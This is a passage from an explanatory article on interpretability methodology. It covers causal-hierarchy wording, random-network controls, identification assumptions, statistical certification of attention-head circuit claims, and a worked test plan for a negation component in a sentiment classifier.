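Human vision illustrates the second principle. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. For the third, Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches. Silencing one brain region immediately disrupts a bird's song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing disturbs downstream circuits, so its effect overstates the region's own contribution. Ablation in a network with fixed weights is always sudden in this way.

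Applying the fifth principle can lead a researcher back to the first. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which sparse autoencoders trained from different random starts learned different individual features, but the subspaces those features occupied were reproducible. This suggests that the subspace is the better unit. Hu and colleagues therefore describe the principles as a loop, and a single study may address only some of them. But the principles set no thresholds, and nobody has yet shown that following them leads to more reliable conclusions.

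### Matching the wording to the evidence

Researchers also need to word a claim so that it matches the evidence they have. Joshi and colleagues propose sorting both the claim and the evidence by the three levels of Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy. For the "not good" classifier, the levels would be:

- **Association:** activations in layer 3 predict whether the sentence contains a negation.
- **Intervention:** replacing those activations changes the verdict, on average, over the sentences tested.
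- **Counterfactual:** the verdict on this particular sentence would have been positive if the activations had been different.

Evidence at one level does not support a claim at a higher one. If the claim is too strong for the evidence, the researcher can run a stronger experiment or weaken the wording. The checklist also has entries for the exact quantity measured, the alternative explanations not yet ruled out, the conditions varied, and the models and inputs the claim covers.

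The step from intervention to counterfactual is easier in a network than the hierarchy suggests, because a researcher can rerun the same sentence with one activation changed and need only specify whether later components are allowed to change in response. Moving from "a circuit that produces this behaviour" to "the circuit that produces it" is much harder, because the researcher must rule out the alternatives.

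Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals. They judged that 53.5% used language that could suggest a higher level of evidence than the method provides. The figure was 47% if they excused conventional phrases such as "the circuit".

These percentages are rough. The researchers did not formally sample the papers, and a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main coding under human oversight. When seven models repeated the coding with a fixed prompt, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. The coding rules also treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, while the paper's own checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. Under the checklist's definition, a paper that reports a successful probe and writes "encodes" makes no claim beyond its evidence. The study is better evidence that the field uses verbs ambiguously than that half of the field's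 claims are overstated, and Joshi and colleagues warn against using it to call the findings untrustworthy.

### Five stages on a real model

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, turns similar advice into a five-stage procedure and runs all five stages on GPT-2 small. The task is to complete a sentence with the right name, as in Wang and colleagues' study.

| Stage | What Munigety did | Result |
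|---|---|---|
| Probe design | wrote down seven hypotheses | most of them confirmed |
| Feature extraction | trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on layer 9 | each of 16 names had a feature that was strongly active when that name was the right answer and weakly active when it was the repeated name |
| Causal validation | patched heads and ablated features | head 9.9 alone recovered 102% of the score difference; ablating a name's feature lowered that name's lead by 0.67 |
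| Robustness | changed the nouns, the names and the sentence frame | the heads' effects held up; the features' effects weakened |
| Deployment | used the features as a monitor, with assumed costs | estimated cost of $8.96 per 1,000 queries, against $1,000 without a monitor |

Ablation, the third stage, showed that the features extracted in the second stage contribute to the model's answers but are hardly necessary. Removing 15 of them at once reduced the right name's average lead only from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still answered 98.4% of prompts correctly. Without this correction, a researcher could easily have reported from feature extraction alone that the model represents "Mary is the indirect object" with a particular feature and uses it to answer.

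The most selective features weren't the most influential, either. The feature for "Sid" was 321 times as active when Sid was the right answer as when Sid was the repeated name, and ablating it lowered the lead by 0.34. For "Jane" the ratio was only 19, but ablation lowered the lead by 1.16. Across ten features, selectivity and the effect of ablation had a correlation of −0.56. With so few features, a correlation that strong would occur by chance about 9% of the time, so we can safely conclude only that high selectivity doesn't guarantee a large effect.

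In the fourth stage, Munigety reworded the prompt as "After Mary and John arrived at the store, it was John who handed a drink to". Head 9.9 still recovered 96% of the score difference. The features were nearly as active as before, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. A feature can therefore remain a good detector while losing much of its influence. The size of the fall is uncertain because the earlier stage measured an average effect of 0.67, not 0.89, with the original wording. The two measurements for "Sid" also differed, at 0.34 and 0.85.

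Two details show how a procedure can include every step and still miss something. One hypothesis allowed for the ablated features to be necessary, to contribute, or to have no effect, so hardly any result could have counted against it. Munigety calls head 10.7 a backup name mover, although patching it gave a recovery of −0.54. A head that lowers the right answer's score fits Wang and colleagues' description of a negative name mover.

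Munigety acknowledges that the savings in the final stage rest on assumed figures, including $50 for each mistake that reaches a customer and mistakes in 2% of queries. A larger problem is that the monitor detects a name rather than a mistake. The tests of its accuracy compare prompts in which a name is the right answer with prompts that don't contain the name. Nobody checked whether the features reveal that the model has chosen the wrong person.

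### Running the analysis on a random network

None of Munigety's stages includes a comparison with a network that has learned nothing. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that every such analysis needs one. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

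Interpretability methods can produce similar results. Probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and alignment searches have all found plausible structure in networks with random weights. The remedy that Méloux and colleagues propose is a hypothesis test:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record a score, such as the accuracy of a probe.
2. Give the same architecture random weights and apply the same method. Repeat this B times.
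3. Calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

A small p means that random computation rarely does as well as the trained network.

They tried this on BERT, comparing the trained model with 20 random versions. A probe used a layer's activations to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It clearly beat guessing on every layer of the trained model, which many researchers would count as a discovery, but on no layer did it do significantly better than on the random networks. A second set of probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, and these did do significantly better on the trained model's middle layers than on the random networks.

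A random network probably does so well on reviews because it scrambles the words' representations without erasing which words occurred. Iyyer and colleagues showed with an averaging network that a model can judge film reviews well from word identity alone. Trained BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers. With 20 random networks, however, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 4.8%, so a layer passes the usual 5% test only if it beats all 20. A larger set of random networks might have confirmed the advantage.

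The choice of random network also affects what the comparison measures. When testing whether Pythia-160M represents the locations of places, Méloux and colleagues kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the blocks above them. Their comparison therefore measures what the later layers add to the embeddings, whereas randomising the whole network would measure what training adds to the architecture.

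This control adds little to a plain claim that a model relies on a feature. Deleting "not" may well change a random classifier's output, and an occlusion score that reflects the change is correct. The control matters when the claim is that training produced a particular structure. Even then, it rules out only one alternative explanation, and Méloux and colleagues call it "a very low bar".

### Stating the assumptions

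Beating a random network shows that a result is unlikely to be an artefact of the method. A claim about mechanism requires further assumptions, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) argues that researchers should state them. The paper distinguishes validation, which measures what happened after an intervention, from identification, which explains why that result points to one mechanism.

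| Method | Typical validation | Assumption left untested |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | the patch changes the output | the circuit includes every route, and the patch wakes no dormant one |
| Steering with a sparse autoencoder | activating a feature changes behaviour | the dictionary's features are the network's own units |
| Causal abstraction | interchange accuracy is high | the search found a real match and not an accident of optimisation |
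| Probing with ablation | removing a direction changes behaviour, or does not | the concept is confined to that direction, and the ablation removed all of it |

Lin and Liu borrow their remedy from economics, where authors who claim a causal effect must say what would have to be true for their data to show it. They propose that the abstract state whether the paper makes a causal claim and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. The main text should list the assumptions in a numbered section. Authors should test each central assumption, show how sensitive the conclusion is to it, or say what finding would count against it. They should also explain how the conclusions would change if the assumption failed.

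Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers. None had a dedicated section on assumptions. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and another three did so in part. The sample was small and deliberately chosen, and one person coded the papers.

In a second audit, two coders reviewed 30 papers. They again recorded no dedicated section, but they had read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they couldn't tell whether the main text contained one. Either 19 or 26 of the papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how disagreements between the coders were settled.

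Looking for a dedicated section can also miss relevant tests. In their study of GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues directly tested whether their circuit was complete by searching for the most damaging sets of heads to remove, and they reported the unfavourable result. Yet the first audit records no test in the study that could have counted against the circuit. A numbered section would have made the assumption easier to find, but the test was more useful for judging how far to trust the circuit.

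### Registering a circuit claim and its cost

A researcher who has stated the claim and its assumptions still has to decide how many interventions are enough. He and colleagues, whose experiments showed that equally accurate networks can have different circuits, answer this with a quantity they call *information distance*. It measures how much evidence an average trial provides, under the best available experiment, for distinguishing the real network from the most similar network in which the claim is false. If the distance is D and the researcher accepts a probability α of asserting a false claim, then

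average number of trials needed ≥ log(1/α) / D,

where log is the natural logarithm. If D is zero, as it is for the recurrent network and the chain observed only at a delay of two updates, no number of trials is enough.

A researcher might test, with α at 5%, whether swapping a certain set of attention heads switches the model's answer more than 90% of the time. If the true rate is 94%, D is 0.0102 and she needs at least 293 swaps on average. This minimum rises to about 1,260 at 92% and about 5,230 at 91%, so halving the gap between the true rate and 90% roughly quadruples the number of swaps needed. GPT-2 small's best three heads only just exceed 90% on the name prompts, and certifying this took a median of 93,916 swaps in simulated audits. For the model trained with seed 21, whose best pair exceeds 90% by a wide margin, it took 528.

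Because a small pilot gives a rough idea of D, a researcher can predict the cost before the real test. He and colleagues did this for seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters:

1. Search all the attention heads for small sets that carry the answer.
2. Estimate the success rates of the best sets on pilot prompts.
3. Write down the claim, the candidate sets and the predicted number of swaps.
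4. Run swaps on fresh, randomly drawn prompts until the evidence reaches the agreed level.
5. Check the winning set on a separate sample.

They certified 220 of the 223 claims they tested, and every certified set passed the final check. The success rate was high partly because they registered only claims that the pilot supported. The number of swaps fell within the registered 80% range for 89% of the certified claims, so the ranges were slightly wider than necessary. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, they predicted that certifying two heads for naming capitals would take 172 swaps, and it took 132.

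A separate experiment tested how often false claims are accepted. Researchers usually measure candidate circuits on a batch of prompts and report whether the best one exceeds a threshold. He and colleagues set the threshold half a percentage point above the best circuit's true rate, so the claim that it exceeded the threshold was false. The usual practice accepted this claim 38% of the time on 100 prompts and 16% on 2,000. A rate near 90% measured on 100 prompts is typically off by about three points, which is much larger than the half-point gap. He and colleagues' own procedure accepted none of these false claims in 3,600 simulated audits.

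The amount of testing needed also depends on the claim. Finding one successful pair of heads shows that some pair is enough, but showing that no pair is enough requires ruling out every pair, which took between 110,000 and 330,000 swaps. Showing that a circuit is the smallest possible therefore takes much more testing than showing that it is sufficient.

Certification deals with sampling error, but it takes the kind of intervention and the range of prompts as given. It also does not establish what the heads in a certified set do.

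### A test plan for "not good"

Suppose a researcher has full access to the sentiment classifier and suspects that one component records whether the adjective is negated. She can copy that component's activation from "The film was not good" into two other sentences, "The film was really good" and "The film was really bad". Using the values from the earlier example, with "really" worth 0, the possible roles predict these scores:

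| The component holds | Score for "really good" after the swap | Score for "really bad" after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| nothing the model uses | +2 | −2 |
| a fixed amount for "not", −3 | −1 | −5 |
| the finished verdict, −2 | −2 | −2 |
| whether the adjective is negated | −2 | +2 |

The first swap, between sentences that differ only in "not", turns the verdict negative in three of the four cases, so it shows that the component is relevant but gives little evidence about its role. The second swap turns the verdict positive only if the component records negation, so the researcher should register that prediction in advance. If a pilot suggests that the swap works for 95% of sentence pairs and she wants to claim that it works for more than 90%, she should plan at least 180 swaps.

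The full plan starts with the cheapest test. The last row is about the reviewer, so no experiment on the classifier can settle it.

| Claim | Supporting evidence | Refuting result | Rival still standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict relies on "not" | Deleting "not" or replacing it with "really" turns the verdict positive | The verdict stays negative after both edits | "Not" is simply a negative word |
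| The model combines "not" with the adjective | "Not" lowers the score of "good" and raises that of "bad", including for adjectives rare in training | "Not" lowers both scores | The model has memorised common phrases and treats rare ones differently |
| A layer holds information about which word "not" applies to | A probe finds it in new sentences, and does better than on random networks | Random networks do as well | The information is present but unused |
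| One component affects the verdict | Swapping its activation between "not good" and "really good" shifts the score in both directions | No shift either way, even with suspected backups removed | The component holds a fixed amount or the finished verdict |
| The component records whether the adjective is negated | Copying its activation from "not good" into "really bad" turns the verdict positive in over 90% of fresh pairs | The verdict usually stays negative | It records something else that agrees with negation in these sentences |
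| A later component uses this record to reverse the adjective's value | The swap stops working when the later component keeps its original activation | The swap works as well as before | The later component only passes on a reversal made elsewhere |
| The account covers negation in general | The same swaps work in real reviews with "never", "hardly" and double negatives | They fail for some of these | Untested sentences use another route |
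| Writing "not" changes the reviewer's star rating | Reviewers randomly told to avoid "not" give different ratings | Ratings are the same in a large trial | The instruction changed how they thought about the film |
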